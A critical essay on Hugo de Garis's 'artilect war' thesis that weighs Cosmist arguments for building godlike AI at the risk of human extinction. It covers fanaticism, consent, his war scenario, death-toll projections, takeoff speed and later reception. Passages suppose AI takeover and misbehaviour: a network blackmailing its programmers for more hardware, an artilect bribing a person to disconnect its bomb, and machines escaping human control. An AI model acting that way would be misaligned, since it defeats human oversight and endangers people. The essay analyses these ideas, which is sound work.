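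This argument is hard to answer. The usual reply is that people don't apply the rule to each other. Einstein's life was not worth two of his neighbours' lives. On this view, any being that can reason, make plans and object to what others do to it has the same claim to life as any other, so an artilect would be people's equal. A Cosmist can object that this threshold is suspiciously convenient for humans, and philosophers don't agree on why it should lie there. It is reasonable to think that an artilect might be worth more than one person.

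That doesn't show that an artilect would be worth a trillion trillion people, because nobody knows how fast worth would rise with capacity. A hand-held artilect would have a bit rate 10²⁴ times the brain's. If worth rose with the square root of the bit rate, it would be worth 10¹² people, or a hundred times a population of ten billion. With the cube root, it would be worth 100 million people, or one per cent of that population. If every tenfold increase in bit rate added the same amount of worth, starting from one flip a second, it would be worth two and a half people. De Garis gives no reason for choosing strict proportion over any of these rules.

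### How small a chance would be enough

Suppose de Garis's figure is right anyway. If one artilect is worth 10²⁴ people and ten billion (10¹⁰) people are at stake, a chance p of getting the artilect is worth the certain death of everyone as long as

p × 10²⁴ > 10¹⁰, which means p > 10⁻¹⁴.

That is one chance in a hundred trillion, about 340,000 times less likely than winning the American Powerball jackpot with a single ticket. Counting future generations raises the required chance. If the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each person lived for a century, 10¹⁶ people would live during that time.

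| Worth of one artilect | Text | People at stake | Chance that would justify certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ people | 2001 manuscript | 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| 10²⁴ people | 2001 manuscript | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10⁸ |
| 10³⁶ people | February 2001 essay | 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10²⁶ |
| 10³⁶ people | February 2001 essay | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10²⁰ |

De Garis doesn't propose any such gamble. He thinks people will probably be able to build artilects, and the danger he describes comes after they succeed. But the calculation also affects people who doubt his valuation. Someone might think it has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being correct. Even if artilects were otherwise worth nothing, the expected worth of one would still be 10¹² people, a hundred times the number at stake. That person seems to have a reason to become a Cosmist while believing that Cosmism is almost certainly wrong.

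Decision theorists call this kind of reasoning fanaticism. A fanatic in this sense prefers a tiny chance of a large enough good to the certainty of a modest one. The term doesn't refer to the zeal that de Garis expects of Cosmist leaders.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One of his arguments starts from the claim that most people would swap a guaranteed good for a 99 per cent chance of something vastly better. They should then accept a slightly lower chance of something vastly better again, and so on. If every swap is an improvement, the last option must be better than the first. After about 3,200 swaps, each cutting the chance by one per cent, the chance is one in a hundred trillion. To reject the conclusion, a person has to refuse at least one of the swaps, even though each looks like an improvement.

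The argument is strong, but it shows only that some prize would be big enough to justify the gamble, and a Cosmist needs to show that 10²⁴ people's worth is enough. Someone who insisted on doubling the prize at every swap would eventually demand about 10⁹⁶⁵ times the original good. Only a person who accepted barely more than a one per cent gain for each one per cent loss would find de Garis's prize big enough.

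Critics of fanaticism often say that people may ignore very small chances. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 has roughly that chance of dying within the next day and doesn't worry about it. Bradley Monton defended a modern version in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Such a threshold makes de Garis's figure much easier to dismiss, but small risks can add up wherever the threshold is set. If 20,000 factories each had one chance in 20,000 of causing a disaster, each owner could ignore the danger under Buffon's rule, yet a disaster somewhere would be more likely than not.

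A better reply to the Cosmist is that an artilect able to be a trillion trillion times happier than a person could perhaps also be that much more miserable. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of a blissful artilect is a reason to build it, the same chance of a tormented one is an equally strong reason not to. De Garis says nothing to suggest that bliss is more likely. His method gives some cause for worry, since he wanted to evolve artilects, and animals evolved pain because it helped them survive.

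Even a Cosmist who was sure that artilects would flourish should be in no hurry to build one. If an artilect could live for a billion years, starting a century late would lose it about one ten-millionth of its life. Waiting would be worthwhile if another century of research raised the chance of success by more than that. Until somebody builds an artilect, people are the only beings known to be able to build one, so a war or accident that killed everyone would destroy the prospect of artilects, which Cosmists value most. Their willingness to fight makes sense by their own values only if they expect a Terran ban to last for ever.

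### What the story about bacteria shows

De Garis defends his valuation with his story about the visitor who stops bacteria from evolving, not with a calculation. The story does support the modest point that people's inability to imagine what artilects would create doesn't prove it would be worthless. No bacterium could have appreciated Beethoven, yet the Ninth Symphony is valuable.

If people couldn't understand an artilect's work, that wouldn't prove the work was valuable. A mouse can't understand a physics paper or a page of random symbols, and a person might be similarly unable to tell which of the two an artilect's work resembled.

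The story's readers approve of many-celled life partly because they owe their existence to it, and almost any successors would approve of their own origins for the same reason. Machines that cared only about making paperclips might consider the day they replaced humanity the best in history. So we can't use successors' approval to tell a replacement worth dying for from a pointless one.

People can also approve of a result in hindsight without excusing how it came about. If the founders of a fine city massacred the people who lived there, its present inhabitants may love the city and owe their lives to its existence, and still say that the massacre was wrong and that someone should have stopped it. De Garis moves from being glad that a change happened to thinking it would be right to bring about another that does the same harm.

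Using bacteria in the story obscures this gap, because killing bacteria wrongs nobody. Unlike bacteria, people make plans for next year, have children they hope to see grow up, and can ask others to stop. In a fair parallel, the early Earth would be full of creatures that knew what was coming, and many of them would beg the visitor to prevent it. It would then be much less obvious that the visitor should leave them to die for the sake of a symphony.

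### Who may impose the risk

Suppose the Cosmists were right that a world with artilects would be better even if people died out. They would still need the right to risk other people's lives to bring it about. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and sharing out the organs. More people would survive, but nearly everyone thinks this would be murder, because the visitor hasn't agreed and his life isn't the surgeon's to take. A Cosmist imposes a risk of death, which is less bad than certain death, but imposes it on everyone alive.

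In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans make this complaint when they call the Cosmists selfish. The objection can't be that every risk needs everyone's consent, because that rule would also forbid ordinary risks such as air travel. In 2008, CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, switched on its largest particle collider without asking the world's permission, even though critics had warned that it might create a black hole that would swallow the planet.

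A Cosmist could cite the collider as a precedent, but the physicists had evidence that it was safe. Cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions on the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, and those bodies were still there. There is no known natural test of artilects, so the Cosmists have no similar evidence.

The best Cosmist reply is to put the matter to a vote. Societies let people impose risks on each other under rules that everyone has had a say in. If humanity debated artilects for decades and a large majority then chose to build them, the Cosmists would be carrying out a public decision. A ban would also do harm, by denying the majority what it most wanted. This reply fits de Garis's repeated demand that humanity discuss the question early and decide for itself.

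De Garis doesn't tell his audiences how large the risk is, though, so their agreement wouldn't be informed consent. A surgeon who refused to discuss the odds wouldn't really have obtained a patient's consent. Nor can a majority consent on behalf of everyone else. Even with the most favourable split de Garis reports, 60 to 40, four billion people out of ten billion would have said no. They might all be killed as a result, so they couldn't count on another vote, as people who lose an ordinary election can.

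De Garis once made this objection himself. As a young man he was liable for conscription to fight in Vietnam, and he recalls in the manuscript that this made him hate his own government: "How dare they force me to risk my life to defend their ideology!" Australia's government was elected, but he didn't think that gave it the right to risk his life. He avoided conscription by finding an antiwar psychiatrist, who talked to him for two minutes and diagnosed a severe personality disorder. Someone who didn't want to risk their life for Cosmism would have no similar way to opt out.

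A Cosmist might say that the stakes are too high for consent to matter. Many people who believe in individual rights accept that it could be right to kill one innocent person to save a million, and an artilect is supposedly worth far more than a million people. But those million people are alive and will die without help, whereas an artilect that nobody builds loses nothing. To override people's refusal, the Cosmist would have to believe that failing to create a wonderful life is as serious as ending one, and apply this belief to billions of people who reject it.

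## How the Cosmists organise and fight in his scenario

De Garis expects the Cosmists to act without everyone's consent. In chapter 6 of the 2001 manuscript, he imagines how they might go from running companies and laboratories to hiding on an asteroid and fighting a war with the Earth. He admits that he can't know the future and calls the later steps speculation, but he is surer of the outcome because he thinks that most routes end in a major war.

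Most people at de Garis's lectures told him they felt strongly both ways about building godlike machines, which makes a war over the question hard to believe at first. In his scenario, people willing to fight could emerge because the doubters leave at almost every step and the committed stay. He spells this out only for weapons laboratories, but it happens elsewhere in the scenario too.

### Companies and armies

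The first people to defend the research may have no interest in artilects. The head of a company that sells household robots will lose money if the public turns against the robots, and a minister will worry about jobs. To these leaders, the public's fear is what de Garis calls the "Terran problem". He expects most of them to become Cosmists because it will be "very much in their self-interest". They will use Cosmist arguments to win people over but keep quiet about how intelligent later machines could become, since that would frighten customers.

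De Garis based this picture partly on people he had met. The World Economic Forum invited him to Davos every four years as a scientist, and the company heads there struck him as intelligent, visionary and enormously conceited. He admits that he can't be sure how they would react, and that some might turn Terran after seeing what their own companies were making.

But an executive who repeats Cosmist arguments to protect sales is not a Cosmist by de Garis's definition, which requires accepting the risk of extinction. The executive wants a slightly better robot next year, probably believes it is safe, and would be happy to stop well short of an artilect. Counting such people as Cosmists makes the faction look much larger and richer than it is. Some would no doubt come to believe the arguments they repeated, but de Garis gives no reason to think most would.

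Defence officials who fear a rival country's weapons can likewise pay for the research without any feeling of awe.

### How a laboratory fills with Cosmists

De Garis expects some weapons researchers to become alarmed and resign, leaving a higher proportion of Cosmists. Civilian researchers harassed by Terrans may move to military laboratories for protection. In time, the laboratories may ask young applicants about their views and prefer Cosmists. A secret Terran who stayed to sabotage the work would do some temporary damage, then be tried for treason and replaced by a Cosmist.

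The resignations alone could change a laboratory without anyone planning it. Suppose one has 50 Cosmists and 50 doubters, and a fifth of the doubters resign each year. The managers replace them without asking about their views, so half the newcomers are doubters as well. The number of doubters then falls by a tenth each year:

doubters after n years = 50 × 0.9ⁿ

After ten years, about 83 of the 100 researchers are Cosmists and 17 are doubters, although nobody has changed their mind. This happens even if the managers don't screen for Cosmists. If they hired only Cosmists, the shift would be faster, and about five doubters would be left after ten years.

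A worried researcher who resigns leaves the work to people who worry less. Resigning may still be the better choice, because the researcher can then warn the public, and a laboratory that keeps losing experienced staff may make slower progress.

The screening itself is less plausible. A defence ministry wants weapons that obey orders, so a researcher who would risk everyone's life to build an uncontrollable machine is a danger to it. The ministry has more reason to hire people who think the risk is small or that their country must build the machine first. The researchers who remain would then be those willing to continue for any reason, including patriotism, curiosity or a good salary. They would do much the same work as Cosmists, and whether any of them believed in Cosmism would matter only if their government told them to stop.

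### From an accident to a ban

De Garis expects people to complain about intelligent machines for a long time while they go on buying them. Journalists will repeat the warnings until the public is tired of them. Small Terran groups will sabotage companies and assassinate their chiefs, and the companies will hire bodyguards for their best researchers. Most people will put up with the machines as long as the machines hurt nobody.

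De Garis thinks a machine will sooner or later do something terrible. A household robot might poison its owners, soldier robots might get out of control, or a network might threaten to switch off millions of machines unless its programmers gave it more hardware. One accident may not be enough to make governments act, because so many people will earn their living from the industry, but a series of them would force governments to ban machines above a certain level of intelligence. Some countries will hold out. The others may impose an economic embargo on them, and further accidents will strengthen the Terrans inside those countries. He thinks every country will most probably adopt Terran policies eventually.

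The Cosmists' need to flee is hard to reconcile with de Garis's argument about military momentum. If he is right that the United States and China can't stop, and that both will protect their weapons laboratories even from a Terran majority, the Cosmists can stay in those laboratories. The momentum was weaker than he claims if every government enforces a ban. A bad enough accident might make both governments more afraid of their own machines than of each other. But governments that had learned to cooperate over this danger would be better placed to prevent the war he predicts.

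Companies and governments had supported the research out of self-interest, but after the ban, a company that continues risks prosecution and a government risks an embargo. Universities dismiss committed Cosmists, the police spy on them at home, and fanatical Terrans murder some of them. People who did the work for money find other jobs. Those who go underground or abroad must want artilects for their own sake, so this is the first stage of the scenario that requires believers. De Garis says that from then on the Cosmists will "need to be more fanatical".

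### The secret colony

De Garis says that as a Cosmist leader he would form a small, secret elite and set up a colony of several hundred people in space, probably on an asteroid. He considers two alternatives on Earth. A hidden laboratory might not survive a single leak, and an openly Cosmist state, founded as the Zionists founded Israel, would be an easy target for nuclear weapons. Colonists on an asteroid would see an attack coming in time to escape. They couldn't go much further this century, because the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away. Cyborgs might join them, since both groups would be hiding from the Terrans.

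The colony has to be small to keep its secret, but a small group will take many years to build an artilect, and de Garis recognises that the longer they take, the more likely they are to be found out. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes used three scandals that insiders had exposed to roughly estimate how often people who know a secret give it away. He calculated that a conspiracy should have fewer than 1,000 members to last a decade and fewer than 125 to last a century.

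By that estimate, a few hundred colonists could hide their purpose for a decade or more. But they would depend on many people on Earth to build their rockets and supply their equipment. Most of those people might believe the cover story, but some would have to know the truth, and an investigator could discover it by tracing the money. The plan therefore needs rich believers, which is why de Garis's former industrialists are so important to it.

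### Why the stand-off ends in war

In the manuscript, de Garis gives the colonists powerful weapons so they can threaten Earth if the Terrans discover what they are doing. He compares the result to the balance of nuclear terror between the United States and the Soviet Union. That comparison should give him some hope, because the two countries never fought a nuclear war.

This stand-off might be more dangerous because each quiet year would bring the colony closer to an artilect, and once it had one the Terrans could no longer win. The political scientist James Fearon described the general problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A side that is growing stronger can't make a believable promise not to use its strength later, so its opponent may prefer to fight now. A Cosmist promise would be even harder to believe than most, because the Cosmists don't expect to control what they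 are building.

The start of the war changes from one text to the next.

| Text | Where the Cosmists are | How the fighting starts |
|---|---|---|
| Finney, 1997 summary of an interview | In space, where they have fled to build artilects | The Terrans pursue them, and they arm themselves in reply |
| de Garis, 2001 manuscript | In a secret colony that is already armed | The Terrans discover the colony, and each side threatens the other |
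| de Garis, 2008 paper | Apparently on Earth, with their own forces | The Terrans seize control of a world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs |

The roboticist Hans Moravec had also imagined intelligent machines going into space, but Finney notes that Moravec expected them to leave the Earth alone for a while. De Garis expects violence much sooner in all three versions. The 2008 account of how the war begins leaves out the colony, the accident and the ban. In it, de Garis expects the mere sight of ever more intelligent robots to make people panic, burn factories and kill company heads. This shorter version avoids the difficulty of hiding a colony, but it also loses the explanation of why the Cosmists become isolated and desperate.

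In the manuscript, if the Cosmists win the war, they may come back to kill the survivors on Earth, or ignore them and build artilects. If the Terrans win, they will suppress the research even more brutally. But de Garis thinks that a few decades later another secret society will form, learn from the first one's mistakes, and try again. He expects this to continue until the Cosmists succeed.

His reasoning is that the Terrans have to win every time and the Cosmists only once. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of 22 attempts would succeed is

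1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

or about 90 per cent. But this assumes that only the Cosmists learn from experience. If every defeat halved the chance of the next attempt, their total chance would stay below 20 per cent however often they tried.

De Garis gives a reason to expect the Terrans to improve their weapons. In chapter 8, he considers a happier ending in which the Cosmists escape and build artilects, which then leave the solar system without harming anyone. He thinks this "might just" happen but is unlikely, because billions of Terrans could invent a missile to catch a few hundred colonists. If the Terrans have that advantage, it also weakens his prediction that the colonists will eventually win. A war that killed billions might also leave neither side with the industry to build an artilect.

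### Who the Cosmists are and whom they serve

The Cosmists who fight this war have different motives, and some last longer than others. The profit motive ends with the ban. An official who supported the research for national security wants the country to survive, so he can't accept a serious risk that everyone in it will die. Ego lasts longer, because a man who has spent his life building an industry may be unable to admit he was wrong. But if he also wants to be remembered, somebody has to survive to remember him. Of these motives, only awe gives a person a clear reason to continue even if nobody survives.

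The conflict itself gives Cosmists another motive to fight. De Garis expects younger Cosmists to replace the dead and to hate the Terrans even more than their predecessors did. Someone whose friends have been murdered may fight without caring much about artilects. A small movement could therefore keep finding recruits, and the Terrans may add to their number by killing Cosmists.

The most fanatical leaders reason that more than 99 per cent of all species have become extinct, so an artilect that rises from human extinction "is just nature's way". This is a poor defence, because the fact that everybody eventually dies doesn't excuse murder.

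The Cosmists side with machines that do not exist. People who help an invading army usually hope for money or protection, but an artilect that nobody has built can't pay the Cosmists, protect them, recruit them, give them orders or tell them what it wants. Until they succeed in building one, humans make every decision in the war, so switching off dangerous computers would do little to stop the Cosmists.

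This also separates a Cosmist from the person in another of de Garis's examples, who takes a bribe from an artilect to disconnect its bomb. That person helps an existing machine for a reward and need not believe in Cosmism.

The colonists build their first artilects in secret rooms and let them explore the world as babies do. They then add more abstract abilities, until people are no longer clever enough to improve the design and the artilects have to evolve themselves. The colonists may want to keep the artilects locked up, because one that escaped could reveal the colony to the Terrans. De Garis also accepts that the artilects might turn on their makers, so the colonists might imprison them out of the same fear that made the Terrans want a ban.

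### Whether the war would kill billions

De Garis bases his forecast of gigadeath on a graph of deaths in major wars. He plots 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, and 50 to 100 million for the Second. The only other point is the artilect war, at "billions", which is the figure he is trying to predict.

The answer depends on how one continues the line. Taking 75 million for the Second World War, the toll rose 75-fold in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, a war in 2090 would kill

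75 million × 75^(145/130) ≈ 9 billion people.

If the death toll instead grew by the same number each year, the war would kill about 160 million people. Three wars are far too few to show which projection is right.

He also chose wars that fit his curve. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed around 20 million people between 1850 and 1864, roughly as many as the First World War half a century later. Historians usually put the toll of the Napoleonic Wars at several million, and starting from 5 million would cut his forecast for 2090 to about 1.5 billion. That is still gigadeath, but the forecast depends heavily on an uncertain starting figure.

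On the steeper curve, a major war in 2026 would kill about a billion people, whereas the deadliest wars since 1945 have killed a few million each. De Garis could fairly reply that none of those was a major war in his sense, and that he is predicting how many people such a war would kill if it happened. But then the graph is no evidence that it will happen.

Statisticians study large collections of wars to avoid relying on a few famous ones. Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist who pioneered this work, found in *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (1960) that wars broke out at irregular intervals, much as random events do, and that their frequency fell fairly regularly as their size increased. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset looked for a change in that pattern across 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found no clear trend in either direction.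 The relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another century to count as statistical evidence of a lasting change. His result weakens the optimists' case that great wars are over, and also de Garis's argument, which depends on them getting steadily worse.

Clauset also calculated that, if the old pattern continued, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths would be about 1,300 years. This implies a roughly 2.5 per cent chance of such a war in the second half of this century. Counting civilians, as de Garis does, might double that. The risk is frightening but far below the near-certainty in de Garis's manuscript, and Clauset had to project far beyond any war in his data to estimate it.

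Past wars may be a poor guide to wars with modern weapons. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Global Food Insecurity and Famine* (2022) that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Most would starve, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. De Garis is right to take gigadeath seriously because existing weapons could cause it, even without artilects or the new weapons he expects. But he still has to show that a dispute over artilects would lead people to use existing weapons on that scale.

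### Whether progress would be slow enough

People need time to notice the machines, argue about them and take sides before a war can start. De Garis calls this time the "climbing time", which begins when artilects show the first signs of intelligence and ends when their intelligence starts to rise sharply. If it lasts less than about five years, he thinks there will probably be no artilect war, because the machines will escape human control before the two camps can form.

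A correspondent raised this objection, and de Garis says it made him think more than any other. He concedes that if a few discoveries about the brain were enough to start such a leap, artilects could get away from people "in seconds" and the debate would become irrelevant.

De Garis thinks a leap is unlikely before about 2050. His estimates of how long the climb would take vary. In his reply to the correspondent, he expects it to last decades. In the glossary, he says it would take at least ten years, probably much longer, and begin no earlier than 2030. He thinks the public would need only five to ten years to react and that a war could start within ten.

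De Garis's own illustration of exponential growth shows how sensitive these estimates are. His series begins at 0.1 and doubles at each step, reaching only 12.8 after seven doublings but passing 100,000 after twenty. If a single number could describe a machine's ability, as he supposes, going from 1 per cent of the human level to the full human level would take just under seven doublings. People would have about 20 years to respond if each doubling took three years, but little more than three years if each took six months.

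Even ten years would leave little time for the full scenario. The ban would have to reach every country and the Cosmists would have to establish a colony in space, and several rounds of war decades apart could not fit. De Garis could answer that the ban would allow more time by holding machines at a safe level. But it would have to come early enough and work well enough to do so, and his Terrans act only after machines have begun to cause disasters.

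De Garis expected slow progress because he thought engineers would have to copy the brain piece by piece. That reason no longer holds, but progress could still be gradual for other reasons. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that before a machine able to transform the world arrived, slightly worse machines would probably have changed it a great deal. But he counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, which could leave people less time than the five years de Garis thought they needed.

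If the climb is that short, the Cosmists in his scenario will have no time to go underground or build a colony. The decision will fall to whoever is already in the laboratories and to the people who can tell them to stop. The gradual loss of doubters from those laboratories could matter more than anything the Cosmists might later do on an asteroid, because it can happen before there is a ban or even a Cosmist movement.

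## Who dismissed Cosmism and who took it up

De Garis needed the public argument to start long before the machines arrived. In his February 2001 essay, he bet that the artilect debate would be on everyone's mind "within a few years," but he was wrong. Most researchers who answered him in those years denied that machines would take over, and few discussed whether a godlike machine would be worth the risk.

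### The early critics

Chris Malcolm, a roboticist at the University of Edinburgh, was the bluntest critic. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, Malcolm (2000) collected arguments against the idea that intelligent machines would replace people as the dominant form of life. He was surprised that so many well-educated people took the idea seriously, and he set out to explain why it was "silly". His introduction dismisses such predictions in general, without naming de Garis or addressing the Cosmist claim that artilects would be worth building.

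In *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* (2000), Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex replied by name to de Garis, Hans Moravec and Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading. Whitby accepted that a takeover was possible but thought it improbable and certainly not inevitable. Under the heading *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, he objected that intelligence doesn't bring power, since the cleverest people have never ruled human societies. He also asked why a machine would bother to dominate anyone. Writers who assume that it would may be projecting human motives onto it.

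The point about power is a good one against a machine slightly cleverer than its makers, but weaker against an artilect. People differ much less in intelligence from each other than from chimpanzees, and people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests, although chimpanzees are stronger. The point about motives doesn't answer de Garis's argument, because his artilects could kill people without wanting power over them, just as a person can swat a mosquito without wanting to rule mosquitoes.

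Whitby noticed that de Garis relies on the motives of "pro-robot humans", but he treated human malevolence as a familiar problem, separate from a robot takeover. The artilect war is a war between people, so this distinction sets aside the conflict de Garis was predicting. Whitby recommended failsafe mechanisms, human control over final decisions, and close scrutiny of any government order that tied citizens to a particular technology. He thought machines could take over only if people made a fairly large number of clearly mistaken choices. De Garis's Cosmists would make those choices on purpose and, given their values, would not be mistaken in doing so.

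Whitby ended by congratulating all three men on starting a public debate, and suggested that it was time for "a little more reason".

Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime questioned the value of the machines themselves in *Just an Artifact* (2011), which cites de Garis's 1990 paper as an example of the fear of machine conquest in scientific writing. They argue that people exaggerate both the dangers of AI and their obligations to it because they identify with anything that seems to talk or reason as they do. They consider a thinking machine a product, like a factory or a weapon, whose makers are responsible for what it does. If they are right, a Cosmist who worships an artilect is making this mistake. Their account explains how someone could overvalue a machine, but it doesn't prove that no machine could matter for its own sake.

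Other critics attacked de Garis's engineering. According to a 2006 version of Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis*, which doesn't name them, they accused him of preferring "quantity not quality". They said he presented the complexity of his evolved circuits as a breakthrough, when the harder task was to make that complexity do something useful. Their complaint fits what happened to the CAM-Brain Machine.

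Warwick is harder to classify, because he shared de Garis's fears. In *In the Mind of the Machine* (1998), he predicted that machines could come to dominate humanity. The two men debated in Zurich on 22 March 2000, and de Garis's website announced that he, the Cosmist, had fired the first shot in the artilect war at Warwick, the Terran. In a passage Wikipedia quotes, de Garis recalled asking Warwick which side he was on and hearing that he opposed building artilects. He said he felt a shiver, because he remembered reading how an intellectual quarrel among Russian revolutionaries had ended in civil war.

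Only de Garis reports that answer, and "Terran" doesn't fit what else Warwick said and did. Warwick had a chip put in his arm in 1998, and in his 2000 *Wired* article *Cyborg 1.0* he called being born human "an accident of fate" that people could change. He could consistently oppose building separate machines that might rule people and still want to upgrade himself to keep up with them, which puts him nearer to the Cyborgs. He thought the danger was real but disagreed with de Garis about what to do.

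### Kurzweil and the transhumanists

Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of machine intelligence, agreed with de Garis about most of the technology but disagreed about the outcome. The BBC contrasted their views in 2006 in *Human v2.0*, an edition of its science series *Horizon*. *Introducing humans version 2.0* (Van der Pool, 2006), an article accompanying the programme, describes Kurzweil taking 250 pills a day to stay alive until 2029, by which time he expected computers to match the human mind. After that, he thought people could improve their brains with implants and eventually copy their minds into machines. Near the end of the article, de Garis warns that artilects may treat people as pests. Neither man responds to the other in it, but the programme's website let viewers vote on whose prediction they believed.

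One reviewer thought the contrast was fake. The Register's *BBC abandons science* (2006, also circulated as *With Horizon, the BBC abandons science*) complained that the producers had met their duty of balance with a "sock puppet". It argued that de Garis accepted the programme's shaky premise, that people would soon build godlike machines, and merely called it bad news instead of good. This is a fair criticism of the programme, since a viewer who voted for either man had to accept that premise. It is less fair to de Garis, who had held his view independently for 17 years.

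Kurzweil doesn't seem to have published a detailed reply, although his website carried de Garis's 2001 essay. His books suggest how he would respond. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argues that people will merge with their technology, so intelligent machines will be a continuation of humanity and there will be no separate species to fight. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he called people who refuse to merge MOSHs, for "mostly original substrate humans", and expected the enhanced majority to leave them in peace.

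The two men disagree most on that prediction about the people who refuse. De Garis expects them to number in the billions and to strike before it is too late, while Kurzweil expects a contented minority. Neither had much evidence. Kurzweil could point out that patients accept implants for deafness or heart disease without any talk of war, but their acceptance of a medical treatment is weak evidence of how people would react to neighbours a million times cleverer than themselves.

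By 2012 de Garis had quarrelled with the transhumanists, who want to improve human bodies and minds with technology. One of his targets was the Singularity Institute, a Californian research group that hoped to design AI to stay friendly to people. According to 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012), he repeated his objection that nobody could predict a brain-like machine's behaviour before running it.

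He also argued that Terran politicians would reject the institute's assurances because too much was at stake. This argument has force even if friendly AI is possible, because engineers with a sound proof of safety would still have to persuade frightened people who couldn't follow it. But it depends on politicians being as cautious as de Garis's Terrans, and a government that wanted the technology might gladly accept a bad proof.

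Notaro (2014), in *Transhumanism*, rejected the prediction of war from the transhumanist side, under the subtitle "No Gigadeath War".

### His standing among AI researchers

De Garis attracted journalists more easily than followers. In August 1999 he told the *New York Times Magazine* that the machines were godlike and that "it is human destiny to create them", though he was supposedly still presenting both sides at the time. In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, written when de Garis was 54, the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls him a "Visionary Pessimist". Goertzel also recalls a colleague asking him whether de Garis was "truly insane or not". De Garis didn't mind that many people had told him he looked like a mad scientist.

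Specialists were willing to publish de Garis's work. Goertzel helped to organise the 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can) and to edit its proceedings, which included de Garis's paper on the artilect war as well as one on the China-Brain Project. The organisers evidently thought the war was a fit subject for people trying to build such machines, though printing the paper didn't mean they believed it.

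The most considered judgement of Cosmism by specialists in AI risk is a brief one in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI. They placed de Garis's 2005 book under the heading "Let them kill us", next to the work of the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who thought human extinction wouldn't matter if machines preserved the better side of humanity. They objected that de Garis equates intelligence with value. The heading is unfair to Cosmists who accept only a risk of extinction, but it fits de Garis's own view that extinction would be the lesser tragedy.

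De Garis still had an audience in 2026. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds* announces a conversation for Future Day 2026 between him and Goertzel, one of the few people who had worked with him, following a similar one the year before. The advertised questions were whether an artilect war is inevitable and whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species. De Garis had posed almost the same question in 1989.

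### Goertzel's Cosmism and the Russian one

Goertzel has the strongest direct connection to de Garis. De Garis joined the advisory board of Novamente, Goertzel's AI company, in 2006. Danaylov says the two also edited a special issue of an academic journal on artificial brains. Goertzel called his own philosophy Cosmism in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010).

De Garis took the name from the much older Russian cosmism, whose founder, the Moscow librarian Nikolai Fedorov, died in 1903. Fedorov taught that humanity's "common task" was to use science to defeat death and bring back everyone who had ever died, because the living owed this to their ancestors. The Earth would be too small for them all, so people would have to settle other planets. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the pioneer of rocket theory, knew Fedorov as a young man and shared his hope of living in space.

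Fedorov and de Garis both wanted science to take over the work of religion, but Fedorov couldn't accept the permanent loss of a single peasant, while de Garis could accept the loss of everyone. Tsiolkovsky is closer to de Garis, because he thought advanced beings would be right to eliminate imperfect forms of life if they did it painlessly. There is no sign that de Garis borrowed from Fedorov or Tsiolkovsky.

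Goertzel's manifesto includes "Ten Cosmist Convictions", mostly the work of Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist and writer on technology and religion. Goertzel and Prisco expect people to merge with technology, copy minds into computers, spread through the universe and perhaps resurrect the dead by scientific means, as Fedorov had hoped. They think some people will stay human, with many more options than today, while others will grow into new kinds of being.

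Goertzel imagines a much kinder future than de Garis does. His basic values are joy, growth and choice, and killing everyone who preferred to remain human would completely violate the last. Prisco's position is similar, since he helped write a text in which people gain a place among the stars and don't have to risk extinction for somebody else's sake.

A Cosmist who expects a good outcome can still be a Cosmist in de Garis's sense if they accept the risk. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), Goertzel argued that nobody had shown that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity, but he didn't claim that the danger was zero, and he kept trying to build advanced AI. On that evidence, he meets the definition. He disagrees with de Garis about how likely the catastrophe is and how much it would matter.

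Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for a group of ideologies that they consider influential in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace these ideologies to 20th-century eugenics and argue that people use promises of utopia and threats of extinction to justify building unsafe systems. The C refers to modern cosmism, for which they rely on Goertzel and his manifesto, so the acronym isn't evidence that de Garis's followers run technology companies.

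Even Goertzel's version may have few adherents. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a discussion site for the rationalists in the acronym, said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist." Other critics complain that the bundle combines beliefs that exclude each other, and in 2026 the philosopher Seth Lazar called the concept "highly polemical". De Garis's quarrel with the transhumanists gives these critics an example. Gebru and Torres could answer that they claim shared origins and overlapping membership, and that people in one movement often quarrel. But the label covers both Goertzel's hopes and the rationalists' fears, so it is little evidence of whether a person would accept human extinction, as de Garis's Cosmists by definition would.

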